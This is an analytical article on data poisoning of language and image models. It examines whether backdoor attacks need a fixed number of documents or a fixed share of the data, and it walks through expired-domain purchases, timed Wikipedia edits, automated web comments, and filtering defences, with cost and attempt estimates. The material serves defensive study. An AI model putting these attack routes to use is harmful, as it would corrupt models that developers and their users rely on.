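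This protection would severely limit the size of a language model. To withstand 250 insertions, a developer must split the training data into at least 501 parts, even if the models trained on those parts all vote the same way. Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens to train their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. Splitting those tokens into 501 parts would leave about 520 million in each, enough under the compute-optimal rule for a model with 26 million parameters. The certificate would also cover only one prediction at a time, such as the next token, and a chatbot makes hundreds of those in a single answer.

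## Are models trained on more data harder or easier to poison?

A larger dataset makes poisoning harder if the attack needs a fixed share of the training data, but may make it easier if the attack needs only a fixed number of documents, because the attacker has more places to put them.

For very large datasets, the two assumptions give very different results. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimate that training a compute-optimal model with 500 billion parameters takes 11 trillion tokens. The table goes up to a round 15 trillion and assumes 1,680 tokens per document, the average in the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues.

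| Training tokens | A 0.1% share, in tokens | The same share, in documents | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion (largest set tested) | 260 million | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 3 trillion (Dolma) | 3 billion | 1.8 million | 0.000014% |
| 15 trillion | 15 billion | 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

We know that 250 documents are enough only for the first row. The other rows extrapolate beyond the largest model tested (13 billion parameters), and the last dataset is 58 times the size of the largest one tested.

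Even if the extrapolation were badly wrong, the attacker would need far less than 0.1%. In the experiments, the number of poisoned documents required grew by a factor of less than 2.5 while the dataset grew 43-fold. If it kept growing at that maximum rate, the attacker would need about 670 documents at 15 trillion tokens. If it began to rise in proportion to the data just above 260 billion tokens, as the toy model with forgetting allows, they would need about 14,400, which is still about 600 times fewer than the 8.9 million that make up 0.1%.

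The 0.1% budget was never a measured minimum. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor also survived at 0.001%, which at 15 trillion tokens would be about 89,000 documents of this length. The realistic disagreement is therefore whether a gibberish backdoor needs hundreds of documents or tens of thousands, and nobody has a comparable range for more complex behaviours.

### Which attackers hold a share?

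Whether a larger dataset helps the attacker also depends on how their access grows.

| | The attack needs a fixed number | The attack needs a fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls a fixed number of examples | No change | Harder |
| The attacker controls a fixed share of the data | Easier | No change |

Someone who runs a website with 300 pages controls the same number of pages however much of the web a developer collects, but those pages make up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

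A company that supplies 2% of a developer's annotations controls a fixed share of the data, so it writes 20 examples in a fine-tuning set of 1,000 and 2,000 in a set of 100,000. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo took 50 to 90 poisoned examples at either size, so the company could easily plant it through the larger set but not the smaller one. A single annotator can only do so much work in a week and so, like the website owner, controls a roughly fixed number of examples.

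If a source that developers always include stops growing, an attacker who controls part of it controls a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. According to Carlini and colleagues, English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. These figures don't all use the same unit, but Wikipedia's share has clearly fallen. An attacker who could alter the same thousand articles each time would control a shrinking share of the data.

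Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier with scale because the opportunities to insert poison grow with the dataset, while the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant. This is the "easier" case in the table, and it holds if the extra data come from the open web. If the developer instead adds licensed books or text from its own models, an outside attacker gains no new places to insert poison.

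### Buying expired domains

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a domain lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures at the listed addresses, but they can't change the captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues also calculated what an attacker could buy for $1,000. The last column is calculated from their lower bounds.

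| Dataset | Pictures | Minimum share for $1,000 | Pictures controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |

The share and number of pictures an attacker can control for a fixed sum of money both vary between datasets. With $1,000, an attacker can control an eighth as large a share of LAION-2B-en as of CC-3M, but nearly 90 times as many pictures, because LAION-2B-en is about 700 times as large. Part of the difference in share is due to CC-3M being older, since more domains lapse as a dataset ages. New datasets are vulnerable too. An attacker with $1,000 could control 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it came out, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

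Carlini and colleagues tested whether this is enough for an attack by replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP-style model on it. They chose pictures hosted on domains that an attacker could buy for a total of $1,000. The model gave the targeted picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. A second attack, which aimed to make a safety filter flag an innocent picture as sexual, worked more than 90% of the time.

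Those 1,000 pictures were 0.00025% of the dataset. The earlier attack by Carlini and Terzis used 300 pictures, or 0.01% of a dataset less than a hundredth of the size, and that attacker could also write the captions. The experiments differ in several ways, but the number of poisoned pictures rose far less than the amount of data.

The attack affects only developers who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, and found no sign that anyone had done so.

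The simplest defence is to publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each original picture, so that the developer can discard any file that doesn't match. Six datasets have since added hashes. But hashes also reject pictures that a website has harmlessly resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

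### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. A snapshot contains each article as it was when a program copied it. The program went through the English articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would copy an article, usually to within 30 minutes. An attacker who edits the article shortly before it is copied may get the edit into the snapshot, even if a volunteer soon reverts it.

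Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would make it into a Wikipedia snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to poison 250 articles. To poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, the attacker would have to edit every article, and Carlini and colleagues concede that bans and rate limits would probably prevent that. In 22 of the 35 other languages they studied, the attack looked easier than in English.

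Even 6.5% of Wikipedia would be only about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the data could not do so through Wikipedia, but one who needed to poison 250 documents might.

Wikipedia could hold back each snapshot for a day and apply any reversions made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. An attacker would then need five times as many edits.

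### Posting comments across the web

An attacker can also post comments on other people's web pages. *Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that such a comment reaches the training data with a method called HALFLIFE, which multiplies together the chances of passing each stage between posting and training. The paper applies the method to pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using the filters of Dolma 3.

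| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

An attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability p needs about k/p attempts to place k poisoned pages. For 250 pages, that is roughly 190,000 attempts. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million and describes this as feasible with automated posting.

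Most of those attempts would be on pages with no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, but finding pages that accept comments also takes work. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't post on real websites. They tested posting on a local copy of WordPress and simulated the rest by replacing comments in saved pages.

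The 250-page target may also be too low. A poisoned comment averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000. If the number of poisoned tokens matters, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set to match that total, which would take more than six million attempts.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. In a test of this step, random gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages and the trigger for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests survived in 6.7%, but a claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. To make up for the rewriting, an attacker would need about 80 times as many comments for the gibberish attack, but only about 1.5 times as many for the company claim.

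Buying advertisements doesn't work as a substitute. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots and found no text advertisements in the stored pages, because a browser loads that content later. They also ran the pages in a real browser, but none of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

### Do the comments change the model?

The researchers also trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text that contained claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's preferred company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

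They set the poison as a share of tokens, but every model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can convert the shares to counts of poisoned tokens. The next table pairs runs with similar amounts of poison but very different amounts of clean data. The shift is the difference in percentage points from a clean model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Poison share | Shift towards the attacker's company |
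|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 260,000 | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 280,000 | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 2.6 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 2.8 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 600,000 | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 520,000 | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 6 million | 0.1% | 20.1 |
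| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 5.2 million | 0.01% | 18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, the shift is nearly the same even though the poisoned share differs tenfold. But when the share is fixed at 0.001%, the shift rises from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. So the number of poisoned tokens seems to predict the shift better than the share does, even for an attack with no trigger.

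This evidence is weaker than it looks. Model size grew with the data, as in Souly and colleagues' main comparison. The effect also levels off at around 20 points, so the runs with the most poison look alike. Finally, each poisoned dataset repeated only 40 distinct texts many times, so a developer who removed duplicates would delete most of the poison.

### What does filtering do?

If a filter removes a fraction r of the poisoned documents, the attacker must place k/(1 − r) documents to get k into the training set. To get 250 in, they must place about 25,000 if the filter removes 99% and about 250,000 if it removes 99.9%.

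Extra clean data hinders the attacker only if the attack needs a fixed share of the training data. In that case, a hundredfold increase in clean data has the same effect as a 99% filter, and the attacker needs about 100 times as many attempts. If the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, the extra data makes no difference, but the filter still multiplies the attempts by 100. For the comment attack, a 99% filter would raise the number of attempts needed for 250 pages from about 190,000 to 19 million.

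In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, a filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean text would discard 15 billion clean tokens to catch at most 420,000 poisoned ones. A developer could do without that much data, but nobody could check the discarded text by hand.

A 99% removal rate on known poison also doesn't guarantee the same rate on new poison. LightShed did so well on Nightshade pictures because its developers could generate examples with the same tool. If an attacker finds wording that a filter misses, all the documents with that wording may get through. But access to the filter doesn't always help an attacker. In the comment study, GPT-4.1 revised comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, and their survival rate did not significantly improve. The filters score the whole page, most of which the attacker didn't write.

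Hu and colleagues say that filters must catch almost every poisoned document. That would be true of an attack that works with 250 documents, but their own agent backdoor is easier to stop. With the rare-string trigger, a tenfold cut in poison nearly eliminated the backdoor in single runs, so a filter that caught 90% of the poison might have been enough.

Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, says that attackers were already limited mainly by getting their material into the training data, and less by how many examples they could insert. It argues that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the data could make that page longer. A longer page would contain more poisoned tokens, but it probably wouldn't produce the repeated updates that Souly and colleagues think are needed to poison a model.

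### Does the trend continue to the largest models?

Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and they say that confirming the trend would take far more computing power than they had.

In the comment experiment, by contrast, clean fine-tuning left less of the shift in the largest model (14%) than in the smallest (about 40%) when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. Clean conversations rarely contain Hu and colleagues' trigger, so fine-tuning on them may not remove the backdoor, while a general preference for one company can change whenever fine-tuning changes how the model answers. The effect of size on persistence may therefore depend on the behaviour, and both experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones.

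A model's architecture may matter as well as its size. Souly and colleagues trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for each token. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* contrasts these with leading mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If different experts process different poisoned documents, each expert might learn less from the same 250 documents, but nobody has tested this.

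Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harder goals such as bypassing safety training. Others often leave out these limits when they repeat the result. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* says that attackers need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a model "of any size". The study tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and its 250 documents were already in the training data. In its summary, *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) likewise says that fewer than 300 files can mislead a language model, without limiting the claim to simple behaviours.

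ExecutiveGov also describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that has tried to make chatbots repeat propaganda. It notes that popular chatbots cite the network's domains. A network like this can keep adding pages, so its number of documents isn't fixed. But chatbots can cite pages they find through web search, so the citations don't prove that the pages affected training.

Some would-be attackers want to damage the whole model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make those chatbots useless. The poisoned share of the training data still matters for that goal, so the activists would have to publish more poison as the training data grows.
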